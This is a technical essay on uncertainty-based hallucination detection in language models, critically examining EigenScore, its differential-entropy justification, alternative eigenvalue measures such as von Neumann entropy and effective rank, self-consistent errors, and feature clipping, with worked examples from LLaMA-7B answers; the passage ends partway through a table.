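Chen and colleagues argue that comparing answers in embedding space effectively solves the problem of different wordings with the same meaning. One of their own cases gives this some support. Asked whom the United States won its independence from, LLaMA-7B answered "england" five times, "great britain" four times and "britain" once. "England" shares no words with the other two, so lexical similarity is only 0.415, below its threshold of 0.489, and the answer is wrongly marked as a hallucination. EigenScore is −2.23 and does not flag it. The vectors are fairly close, with a cosine of 0.88 by the two-string formula if "britain" is counted as "great britain". But with only three distinct strings, EigenScore would have stayed below its threshold even if the answers had been three unrelated countries.

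The number of nonzero eigenvalues would count meanings instead of strings only if answers with the same meaning had identical vectors. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) analyze an ideal case in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, a paper on measuring diversity. They prove that if items of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and items of different kinds have a similarity of 0, there is one nonzero eigenvalue for each kind, proportional to the number of items of that kind.

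*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* applies the same idea to sampled answers and tests how far real vectors depart from it. For each of 100 questions about images, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote ten paraphrases of the correct answer and five of a different answer. Ideally, the two largest eigenvalues would be 10 and 5, and the other thirteen would be zero. With hidden states from the best-fitting middle layer, the two largest averaged 11.73 and 1.85. Vectors from a separate model trained to represent sentence meaning came closer to the ideal, with averages of 8.41 and 3.96.

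The thirteen small eigenvalues matter more for EigenScore. The vectors have length 1, so the fifteen eigenvalues add up to 15. That leaves 1.42 for the thirteen small ones with hidden states, and 2.63 with the sentence model. The logarithm magnifies these small amounts. With α at 0.001, ideal vectors would give these fifteen answers an EigenScore of −2.49, compared with −2.72 if all fifteen had the same meaning. With hidden states, the average score could be as high as −0.74 if the 1.42 were spread evenly over the thirteen. Paraphrasing could therefore raise the score by up to 1.75, while a second meaning adds 0.23 in the ideal case. The sentence model leaves even more in the small eigenvalues, so switching to it would not necessarily help a log-determinant score.

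Lau and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the determinant to rise with disagreement. They split the covariance of the answers' vectors into the spread within each meaning and the spread between meanings, and prove that increasing the spread between meanings can't lower the regularised determinant. The proof works because increasing the covariance can't lower any of its eigenvalues. This also holds when the spread within a meaning increases, so the result gives no reason to think that the determinant can distinguish disagreement from rewording. How well it does so depends on the vectors. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) similarly describes EigenScore as critically dependent on the quality of the model's embedding space.

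### Two questions that the scores rank in opposite orders

Two of the published cases show the difference between counting strings and counting meanings. Asked when "they" stopped saying Mass in Latin, LLaMA-7B gave 1969 in nine of its ten samples and 1965 in the other. The wording varied a lot, from "1969" and "around 1969" to a full sentence about the Roman Missal. Asked who said "have you no sense of decency", the model named Joseph Welch five times, Joseph McCarthy four times and Stalin once.

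Chen and colleagues don't report semantic entropy for these questions, but grouping the printed answers by hand gives these figures:

| | Latin Mass | Sense of decency |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the meaning groups | 9, 1 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Distinct strings | 6 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| EigenScore | −1.59 | −1.85 |

The decency question is far more uncertain by semantic entropy, but EigenScore is higher for the Latin question. About 60% of the gap in EigenScore comes from the Latin question's one extra distinct string, which gives it an eigenvalue of 0.033 where the decency question has another 0.001. The second-largest eigenvalue is lower for the Latin question (0.48) than for the decency question (0.81), but this narrows the gap only slightly because the logarithms differ little.

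Raising α to 0.1 nearly closes the gap, but the Latin question still scores higher, at −0.64 against −0.68. Its rewordings are evidently not as close together as the two-answer example assumed. Its eigenvalues after the largest add up to 0.97 before α is added. If all nine answers giving 1969 had the same vector, the lone "in 1965" could contribute at most its own squared length, which is about 0.48 if it is typical. At least half of the total must therefore come from different ways of saying 1969. The longer answers also end in different words or punctuation, which could separate their vectors considerably, since the method uses only the last token's hidden state.

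The semantic entropy figures also depend on how the answers are grouped. A strict entailment model might not accept that "1969" entails either a sentence about the Roman Missal or "1969 when the second vatican council was held". If it put each of those two answers in its own group, the group sizes would be 7, 1, 1 and 1, and the Latin question's entropy would be 0.94, the same as the other question's.

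According to the paper's labels, EigenScore was right both times. The reference answer to the Latin question is "from 1967 onwards", so the graded answer, "1969", counts as a hallucination, and EigenScore flagged it by exceeding its threshold. EigenScore did not flag the answer to the decency question, but the other four scores in the comparison did.

The Latin result is arguably somewhat informative. "Around 1969" is a hedge, and the answer that places the Second Vatican Council in 1969 contains a separate mistake, since the council ended in 1965. Sorting the answers by year discards both signs of weak knowledge, but the hidden states might preserve them.

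But luck seems the more likely explanation. If the model had given the same dates but worded its nine matching answers identically, the one different answer could have raised the score to about −2.36 at most, well below the threshold. The label is also debatable, because Pope Paul VI approved the revised Missal in 1969.

The decency result is even more doubtful. Half of the model's samples named the wrong person, so the model was more uncertain than its low score suggests. EigenScore stayed low because the ten samples contained only five distinct strings, four of them variants of two names. The graded answer happened to be Welch. If it had been McCarthy, whom the model named in four of the samples, the same ten answers and score of −1.85 would have counted as a missed hallucination.

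## Differential entropy and other functions of the eigenvalues

Chen and colleagues justify the log-determinant by arguing that EigenScore represents the differential entropy of the answers in embedding space, which would make it a continuous counterpart of semantic entropy. This argument fails with only ten answers, although the formula has an exact meaning of another kind. Other functions of the same eigenvalues are better candidates for generalising semantic entropy, and some of them give less weight to rewording.

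### The entropy of a Gaussian

Shannon entropy, which semantic entropy uses, applies to separate outcomes that each have a probability. Differential entropy applies to continuous variables and replaces the probabilities with a density $f$:

$$H = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$$

The differential entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian (normal) distribution depends only on the standard deviation. It is 1.42 nats when the standard deviation is 1 and −0.88 nats when it is 0.1. Unlike Shannon entropy, differential entropy can be negative, and it falls without limit as the distribution narrows to a point.

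For a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $C$, the formula is

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\log\det C + \frac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

The second term is the same for every Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, so only the log-determinant matters when comparing their entropies. Chen and colleagues cite this standard result correctly. But $C$ holds the covariances between coordinates, so it is 4,096 × 4,096 for LLaMA-7B, while EigenScore's $\Sigma$ is 10 × 10, with one row and column for each answer. Chen and colleagues use the same symbol for both matrices and don't explain how to get from one to the other.

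### Estimating it from ten answers

The usual way to estimate $C$ is to subtract the mean of the ten vectors from each one and average the products of the deviations. The ten deviations add up to zero, so they span at most nine directions. At least 4,087 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are therefore zero, and the log-determinant is minus infinity whatever the model answered.

A better estimator would not solve this in general. *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix and Optimal Estimation* (Cai, Liang and Zhou, 2013) studies how accurately the log-determinant can be estimated from $n+1$ samples of a $p$-dimensional Gaussian. When $p$ is at most $n$, the log-determinant of the sample covariance is too low on average. With ten samples in nine dimensions, this bias is about 10 nats by the paper's formula. The bias can be corrected, but random error remains. Every estimator has a worst-case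 mean squared error of at least $2p/n$, so accurate estimates require many more samples than dimensions.

When $p$ exceeds $n$, they prove a similar lower bound, a constant times $p/n$. It holds even if the coordinates are known to be uncorrelated with equal variances, so that only the common variance has to be estimated. For ten answers in 4,096 dimensions, $p/n$ is 455.

In that special case, where the variance is the same in every direction, averaging all the squared deviations would estimate it with a typical error of about 30 nats in the log-determinant. A 1% change in the variance shifts the log-determinant by 41 nats, so a detector could distinguish two questions whose variances differed by a few per cent. But the steeply falling eigenvalues in the published cases show that hidden states don't vary equally in all directions. Without an assumption of this kind, ten answers provide no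 information about the variance in the thousands of directions they don't span.

The centring is a smaller problem. A covariance between coordinates requires subtracting the mean answer, which $J_d$ does not do. For vectors as long as those in the published cases, subtracting it would lower EigenScore by at most 0.37. The three lists with two distinct strings would each score 0.36 or 0.37 lower, so their order would stay the same.

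### Sampled answers are not Gaussian

The model can produce only finitely many short answers, and for a given question each answer has one hidden-state vector. The distribution of vectors is therefore discrete. It has no density, and its differential entropy is usually taken to be minus infinity.

Adding Gaussian noise with variance α to each vector would make the entropy finite. If the points are far apart compared with the noise, it is very nearly

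$$H \approx -\sum_s p_s \ln p_s + \text{constant}$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of string $s$. The distances between the points no longer matter.

With α at 0.001, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.032 in any one direction. The vectors for "California," and "california," are about 0.27 apart, more than eight times that, so the approximation holds for them. If we ignore the constant and use the sample shares as probabilities, the entropy is 0.50 nats for the eight-to-two split between the spellings and 0.33 nats for the nine-to-one split between Freddie Mercury and Clare Torry, so the question with one answer in two spellings would look more uncertain than the one whose answers name two different singers.

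EigenScore ranks these two lists in the opposite order, but by a small margin (−2.42 and −2.38). It can do so because the Gaussian formula depends on distances even when the distribution isn't Gaussian. A literal estimate of differential entropy would be little more than an entropy over strings, so the failure of the theoretical claim doesn't by itself count against the detector.

### Spread relative to noise

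EigenScore does have an exact interpretation in terms of Gaussian noise. For any matrix $A$, the products $A^\top A$ and $AA^\top$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, a fact that *Semantic Volume* also uses. Taking $A = J_dZ$, and noting that centring twice is the same as centring once, gives

$$E = \log\alpha + \frac{1}{K}\log\det\left(I_d + \frac{J_dZZ^\top J_d}{\alpha}\right) = \log\alpha + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\left(1+\frac{\mu_i}{\alpha}\right)$$

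where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ before α is added. The large matrix now has a finite log-determinant because every direction that the answers don't reach contributes the logarithm of 1, which is zero.

With base-10 logarithms and α = 0.001, the score starts at −3, and each direction adds an amount that grows with $\mu/α$. For the ten identical Stanley Cup answers, only one direction contributes, and it adds 0.37, which gives the published −2.63. A direction with $\mu$ equal to α adds only 0.03. Once $\mu$ is well above α, each tenfold increase in $\mu$ adds about 0.1 to the score.

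The determinant in this formula belongs to an artificial Gaussian distribution. A sample from it is the sum of the ten centred vectors, each multiplied by an independent standard normal weight, plus noise of variance α in every coordinate. The distribution's entropy exceeds that of the noise alone by half the log-determinant. The score therefore measures how much the ten vectors spread out relative to the noise, and the choice of α determines which differences are large enough to count.

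One can also treat the ten answers as variables and the 4,096 coordinates as observations. $J_d$ is then the correct centring matrix, and there is plenty of data to estimate a ten-by-ten covariance matrix. The entropy is that of the ten numbers, one from each answer, at a randomly chosen coordinate. It is low when some answers' entries can be predicted from the others', so it measures redundancy among the answers. But this assumes that the coordinates are independent draws from one Gaussian, which is doubtful because coordinates have different roles in the network and, as Chen and colleagues show, some activations are extreme.

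Under either interpretation, EigenScore is not an estimate of the model's uncertainty in the usual statistical sense, because it does not converge to a true value as the sample grows. If a model can give only a fixed number of different strings, the number of nonzero $\mu_i$ stops growing while $K$ increases, so the score tends to $\log\alpha$, or −3, for every question. With 100 samples in the same proportions as its ten, the "sense of decency" question would score −2.84 instead of −1.85. Scores from the same number of samples are still comparable, which is all that calculating the AUROC requires, but a threshold chosen for ten samples would not work for a hundred.

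### The theorem in *Semantic Volume*

*Semantic Volume* makes the entropy claim more formally. Its score is also a log-determinant, but the vectors come from a separate sentence-embedding model and are scaled to length 1. Its main theorem is that, for embeddings drawn from a Gaussian centred on the original text's embedding, the log-determinant equals the differential entropy plus a constant in high dimensions. Its second theorem is that thresholds on the two quantities lead to the same decisions.

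The proof has gaps at several steps. To account for the scaling to length 1, it replaces each vector's squared length with the total variance, which leaves out the squared length of the mean. It then drops a term that depends on the total variance, on the grounds that adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the decisions. But the total variance differs between questions and is part of what the score is meant to measure.

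If the mean is zero, as this step of the proof in effect assumes, doubling the length of every vector raises the differential entropy by $d\ln 2$. The score doesn't change, because it is computed from the vectors after they are scaled to length 1. Keeping the mean in the calculation would partly repair this step, but the theorem would then also have to assume that the mean accounts for most of each vector's length, which would make the lengths vary less between questions.

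The last step relies on the sample matrix approaching its expected value as the number of samples goes to infinity. The experiments on answers use 20 samples and reduce the embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to 20 with principal component analysis (a projection onto the directions of greatest variance). The main results of Cai and colleagues require more samples than dimensions, so even after this reduction they do not quite cover this case.

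The paper also tests whether the projected embeddings look Gaussian. The test measures each sample's distance from the mean, scaled by the sample covariance, and compares the squared distances with the chi-square distribution expected for Gaussian data. $R^2$ exceeds 0.8 for 90.5% of ambiguous-query sets and 71.4% of answer sets. However, the distance calculation needs the inverse of the sample covariance, which does not exist for 20 samples in 20 dimensions, so the test must have used different settings or some workaround. The paper describes the theory as an interpretative tool and acknowledges that the embeddings are not perfectly Gaussian.

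*Semantic Volume* further presents semantic entropy as a special case of its score. The argument is that semantic entropy ignores differences within a group of answers while the log-determinant takes in all the spread. That is true, but it doesn't make one a special case of the other. Suppose the embeddings are ideal, so that answers with the same meaning have identical unit vectors and answers with different meanings have perpendicular ones. Two possible sets of ten answers then compare as follows, with EigenScore's α and base-10 logarithms:

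| Sizes of the meaning groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | −2.26 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | −2.01 |

The two scores rank the sets in opposite orders, even though neither set contains reworded versions of the same answer. The log-determinant is higher for the second set because that set has three groups instead of two. *Semantic Volume* uses a regulariser of only $10^{-10}$, which gives the number of groups even more weight. But exact repeats were rare in its samples, so the regulariser had little effect there.

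### Taking the entropy of the eigenvalues

A different function of the eigenvalues does reproduce semantic entropy in the ideal case. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives positive shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and one can take the Shannon entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

This is called the von Neumann entropy and comes from quantum theory. In the ideal case, the eigenvalue shares equal the groups' shares of the answers, so the earlier Australian example has a von Neumann entropy of 0.90 nats, the same as its semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, given a suitable similarity matrix, the two entropies are equal for any grouping, including one weighted by token probabilities.

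Their method, Kernel Language Entropy, applies the von Neumann entropy to similarities computed from an entailment model's verdicts instead of from hidden states. In the version that did best, each answer is a point in a network. The entailment model compares each pair of answers in both directions, and the weight of the link between them is the sum of the two scores, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The method then calculates how heat would spread along the links and treats answers as similar if heat flows easily between them.

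With two answers and a diffusion time of 0.5, for example, the entropy is 0.37 nats if they entail each other, 0.58 if both verdicts are neutral and 0.69 if they contradict each other. Semantic entropy can only be 0 or 0.69 here. A longer diffusion time would bring the 0.37 closer to zero.

Nikitin and colleagues compared this version with semantic entropy, using Llama 3 8B Instruct to label the answers. For Llama 2 70B Chat, it had a higher AUROC on all five datasets, including 0.84 against 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.78 against 0.71 on Natural Questions. For Falcon 40B Instruct, its AUROC was higher on four datasets and slightly lower on Natural Questions. They did not test EigenScore and left similarities based on embeddings to future work, so their results don't show how well the von Neumann entropy would work with hidden states. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) also builds on this entropy,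 but compares the candidate tokens within a claim instead of complete answers.

The exponential of the entropy is often easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of directions. It equals 4 when four directions have equal shares and 1 when a single direction has the entire share. The Vendi score, the diversity measure that Pasarkar and Dieng extend, is this exponential for a similarity matrix with ones on its diagonal. Effective rank is similar but uses singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues $\mu_i$.

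### How much small eigenvalues matter

Unlike a log-determinant, an entropy multiplies each logarithm by the share itself, so a tiny share contributes almost nothing. Suppose ten answers have eigenvalues that add up to 5, and a second direction appears beside the main one. The table gives the increase in each measure, compared with ten identical answers:

| Second direction's share of the total | EigenScore | Entropy of eigenvalue shares | Entropy of singular-value shares |
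|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

For EigenScore, the tiny direction has 29% of the effect of the larger one. With eigenvalue shares, it has only 2%. With singular values, it has 24%, because taking square roots shrinks large numbers by a larger factor than small ones. The choice between eigenvalues and singular values therefore greatly affects how much a slight rewording counts.

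The same pattern appears in the published answers. Ten identical answers have an effective number of 1. With eigenvalues, the number rises to 1.1 for the two spellings of California and 1.3 for the two singers. With singular values, it rises to 1.5 and 1.7. With eigenvalues, the different singer therefore adds nearly three times as much as the different spelling. It adds about one and a half times as much with singular values, and only a quarter more in EigenScore.

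For the Latin Mass and "sense of decency" questions, which EigenScore and semantic entropy rank in opposite orders, the figures are as follows:

| | Latin Mass | Sense of decency |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | −1.59 | −1.85 |
| Effective number, eigenvalues | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Effective number, singular values | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Effective number of meanings (exponential of semantic entropy) | 1.4 | 2.6 |

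Using eigenvalue shares gives the two questions almost the same score, but it doesn't rank them as semantic entropy does, because the nine rewordings of 1969 are too far apart in the hidden states. A better function of the eigenvalues can reduce the effect of rewording, but it can't recover differences in meaning that the vectors don't capture.

Dividing the eigenvalues by their total removes the need for a regulariser, since a share of zero contributes zero. It also removes the scaling problem between implementations, because multiplying the whole matrix by 4,096 no longer changes the result. However, it discards any information in the overall length of the vectors.

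Keeping the shared mean is also useful here, because the common part of the answers provides a baseline for judging the size of their differences. If one subtracted the mean answer first, any list with two distinct strings would have a single direction left and an effective number of exactly 1, whether the strings were two spellings of the same name or the names of two different singers.

### The effective-rank detector

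*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested effective rank directly against EigenScore. The method can combine hidden states from several answers and several layers. With ten answers and five layers, it places 50 hidden-state vectors side by side in one matrix, computes the singular values, divides them by their sum and takes the exponential of the resulting values' entropy. The main experiments use only the middle layer, which gives ten vectors per question, one from the last token of each answer.

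The experiments cover three models and four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ. The sampling temperature was 1, and an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was at least 0.5. The average AUROCs over the four sets were:

| Model | Effective rank, middle layer | Effective rank, five middle layers | EigenScore | Discrete semantic entropy |
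|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.747 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.775 |

Effective rank with the middle layer beat EigenScore in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was only 0.0035, and the largest was 0.0088. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, but the consistency suggests that the gain is real, and effective rank also had the higher average in their tests with 15 and 20 answers. Still, a difference this small would hardly matter to someone choosing a detector.

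The near-tie is not surprising, since singular values give small directions almost as much relative weight as a log-determinant does. Wang and colleagues didn't test the version with eigenvalue shares, which would reduce that weight much more. They describe effective rank as the effective number of semantic categories, but their formula would give 4.2 categories for the Latin Mass question, whose ten answers give just two dates.

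Adding layers did not reliably help. Using the five middle layers lowered the average for one model, raised it for another and made almost no difference for the third. A likely reason is that an answer's vector changes from layer to layer regardless of the model's uncertainty about the answer. Wang and colleagues also measured effective rank within a single answer, over each run of three consecutive layers. The average was around 1.9 for nearly every answer, and the AUROC was only about 0.57.

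The labelling rule makes such small differences harder to interpret. Two of the three models are chat models, which tend to answer in full sentences. The Canberra example showed that a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.5 can label such answers as hallucinations even when they are correct. Longer answers also vary more in wording, which raises both effective rank and EigenScore, so either detector could get credit for flagging a correct but wordy answer.

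## Consistent wrong answers and feature clipping

Asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, LLaMA-7B answered "electors" ten times, which is right. The EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for its ten wrong answers about the Stanley Cup. When all ten answers are identical, the score depends only on the length of the vector they share, so it can't separate a fact the model knows from a mistake it always makes. The other scores that Chen and colleagues print for these two questions do no better:

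| Score | "electors" (right) | "the detroit red wings" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.361 | 0.366 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Lexical similarity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| EigenScore | −2.63 | −2.63 |

Feature clipping, the second half of the INSIDE method, limits extreme activations while the model generates. It is meant to make confident, consistent wrong answers vary so that EigenScore can detect them. Clipping improves detection slightly, but there is little evidence that it works for the reason Chen and colleagues give.

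### How common consistent errors are

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning as all 15 further samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. The paper counts these errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of the errors in larger models.

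Semantic entropy is nearly useless for detecting self-consistent errors. Across four models and the same two question sets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Results below 0.5 are expected because a self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. A right answer can only tie with it, which counts as half a success, or score higher, which counts as a failure. If 80% of the right answers also had an entropy of zero, the AUROC would be 0.4. The few results above 0.5 probably arose because the entropy came from a different draw of ten answers.

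Tan and colleagues did not test EigenScore, but the same argument applies to it whenever the answers are also worded identically. If the wording varies, EigenScore rises above its minimum for both right and wrong answers.

The hidden states contain more information than their spread. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the last token's hidden state. It reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, or 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on the other question set. Adding a classifier that reads a second model's hidden states raised the first range to 0.81 to 0.93. This probably works because models rarely share these mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

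Consistent errors matter most when the goal is a very low error rate. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied systems that answer only when an uncertainty score is below a threshold. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate among answered questions down to 15% unless the system declined almost every question. Lowering the threshold doesn't help once the remaining errors have the lowest possible score.

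The size of the problem depends on the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a trained classifier for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) but a lower one for Qwen3 4B (0.844 against 0.888). Many of Qwen3 4B's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero.

### Whether post-training narrows the answers

Developers usually give a pretrained (base) model further training before release. This post-training can include supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method of preference training. Chen and colleagues used LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B without post-training, so the Stanley Cup case shows that base models also make consistent errors. Post-training seems to make the problem worse, though by very different amounts in different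 models.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and took the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Base models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated, so when their confidence was 70%, about 70% of their most common answers were right. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining encourages this, because a model that was right only 60% of the time at 70% confidence could reduce its training loss by moving some probability away from its most common answer. Preference training doesn't reward calibration in this way, and many post-trained models were overconfident. The base version of Mistral-7B and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO.

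Calibration at a temperature of 1 limits how often a consistent answer can be wrong, but Chen and colleagues sampled at 0.5. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Ten samples all give the likelier answer 11% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 55% of the time at 0.5. If the model is calibrated, the likelier answer is wrong on a fifth of such questions. Some consistent errors therefore come from the sampling temperature and don't require an overconfident model.

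Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured the loss of variety directly, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that targets common misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by the pairs of adjacent characters they shared. These are the percentages of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group:

| Base model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
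|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | not available | 28.5 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The direction is the same in all three rows, but the sizes depend on how the answers are grouped and how long they can be. For the post-trained Qwen3 model, entailment models put all ten answers in one group for only 6.0% to 9.0% of the questions, instead of 28.5%. On 50 questions, the share with a single group fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200. A single group may also contain ten right answers, so these figures measure how often sampling methods have no disagreement to detect, not how often the model is consistently wrong.

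Liu attributes the collapse mainly to DPO, but the main cause varies between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three training stages. Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of it in DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning, increased Think's diversity of meaning on most tasks, but on a set of school mathematics problems it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The training data and settings evidently matter more than the choice of method.

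### The clipping procedure

Chen and colleagues observed that the hidden states in LLaMA-7B's penultimate layer contain many extreme values, and they suggest that these make overconfident answers more likely. Clipping works as follows:

1. During generation, the program keeps the penultimate-layer vectors of 3,000 tokens in a memory bank, adding new vectors and dropping old ones.
2. For each of the 4,096 entries separately, it sets an upper limit that only the top 0.2% of the stored values exceed, and a matching lower limit for the bottom 0.2%. Since 0.2% of 3,000 is six, each limit is close to the sixth most extreme value.
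3. When the model processes a new token, the program replaces any entry beyond a limit with the limit itself.
4. The rest of the network computes the next-token probabilities from the clipped vector, and the program samples from them as usual.

In symbols, an entry $h$ becomes

$$FC(h) = \min(\max(h, h_{min}), h_{max})$$

With limits of −1.5 and 2, for example, an entry of 7.3 becomes 2 and an entry of 0.4 doesn't change. If new tokens resemble the stored ones, about 16 entries per token (0.4%) will be outside the limits.

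Clipping can make the output less predictable, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two candidate tokens would be equally likely except for one entry, whose value of 10 adds 3 to the first token's logit. The first token then has a probability of 0.95. If the effect is proportional to the entry, clipping the entry to 4 reduces the addition to 1.2 and the probability to 0.77. However, if an extreme entry favours the less likely token, clipping it makes the output more predictable.

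### The borrowed idea and the outlier counts

Feature clipping comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a classifier's training data. Chen and colleagues name ReAct, a 2021 method by Sun, Guo and Li, as one of their inspirations. ReAct caps the penultimate-layer activations of an image classifier. Unfamiliar images tend to produce some unusually large activations, which make the classifier overconfident, so the cap lowers its confidence on them more than on familiar images.

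For the idea to carry over to hallucination, wrong answers would have to involve more extreme activations than right ones. Chen and colleagues offer four examples with the average number of outliers in each:

| Question | Average number of outliers | EigenScore without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky" | 15 | −2.63 |
| Top five wine-producing states | 13 | −2.42 |
| Where the first Gulf War took place | 3 | −1.62 |
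| Seasons of *Rules of Engagement* | 2 | −1.60 |

The two questions with many outliers have repetitive answers, and the two with few have varied ones. This fits the claim that extreme activations occur with repetition, but it is very weak evidence, since four chosen examples could show almost any pattern. More importantly, the paper labels all four answers as hallucinations, so there are no right answers to compare and the examples can't show that extreme activations occur with wrong answers in particular. Extreme activations might occur with confident answers, in which case clipping would disturb confident right answers just as much.

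Chen and colleagues also don't define "outlier". If they counted the entries beyond the clipping limits, the average count over all tokens should be about 16. Counts of 15 and 13 would then be ordinary, and the two questions with hardly any outliers would be unusual.

### Why clipping acts only through the sampled text

EigenScore takes its vectors from the middle of the network, and clipping happens near the top. Each layer computes its output from the layers below it, both for the current token and for earlier ones. Clipping can therefore affect the middle layers only by changing which token the program samples next. That token then enters at the bottom of the network and passes through every layer.

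Clipping can thus change EigenScore only by changing the text of the ten answers. The published gains are consistent with this, because lexical similarity, which uses only the text, also improves.

This also helps to explain why the answers to the wine question had more eigenvalues above 0.001 than distinct strings. Changes in the clipping limits could not have separated the middle-layer vectors of identical answers, so it is more likely that the answers were trimmed before printing.

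Clipping has to happen during generation, so it can't be added to answers that already exist. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues compute EigenScore from stored answers and hidden states, and they describe no clipping step. Their results are best compared with the original figures for EigenScore without clipping.

### The gains and the choice of limits

Chen and colleagues tested clipping with two models and two datasets. These are the AUROCs in per cent without and with clipping, using the embedding-similarity labels:

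| Model and dataset | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 68.7 → 70.0 | 74.8 → 76.6 | 79.3 → 80.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 72.8 → 73.4 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 75.9 → 76.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 61.4 → 62.6 | 71.2 → 72.6 | 75.3 → 76.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, Natural Questions | 74.0 → 74.8 | 71.5 → 72.4 | 77.1 → 77.9 |

All twelve figures rise with clipping, and lexical similarity gains the most in every row. Clipping is therefore a way to generate more useful samples for any sampling score, and not really part of EigenScore.

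The gains are small and reported without error bars. An increase of 1.1 points means that about one more in every hundred pairs of a wrong and a right answer is ordered correctly. If about half of the answers on CoQA are right, the standard error of a single AUROC there is roughly half a point. The three scores in each row share the same samples, so the table contains four comparisons, not twelve independent ones. All four show an increase, so a real gain is likely, but chance could account for a good part of its size.

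The gain also depends on where the limits come from. In an ablation with LLaMA-7B, Chen and colleagues tried three sources:

| Source of the limits | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 79.3 | 75.9 |
| Current input only | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Computed beforehand from a batch of inputs | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| Memory bank | 80.4 | 76.5 |

The ablation omits the result without clipping, which appears in the main comparison. Compared with that result, clipping with limits from the current input makes detection worse on both datasets, and limits computed beforehand make it worse on Natural Questions. Only the memory bank improves detection on both. Chen and colleagues suggest that activations may be distributed differently in different datasets, which would explain why fixed limits don't suit every set of questions. But if clipping worked by removing the cause of overconfidence, one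 would expect its effect to depend less on the exact limits.

Because the clipping limits come from the memory bank, a question's score depends partly on the questions before it. If the bank stores every generated token and answers average four tokens, ten answers to a question add 40 vectors, so a bank of 3,000 vectors covers only the last 75 questions. Asking the same questions in another order would change the limits and could change some of the scores.

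### Three cases before and after clipping

The paper shows the answers sampled with and without clipping for three questions. LLaMA-7B's answer to each question is labeled a hallucination, and EigenScore without clipping detects none of them.

| Question | Without clipping | With clipping | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five wine-producing states | California 10 | California 5, New York 2, Washington 2, Michigan 1 | −2.42 → −1.32 |
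| Who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky" | Freddie Mercury 10 | Freddie Mercury 9, Clare Torry 1 | −2.63 → −2.38 |
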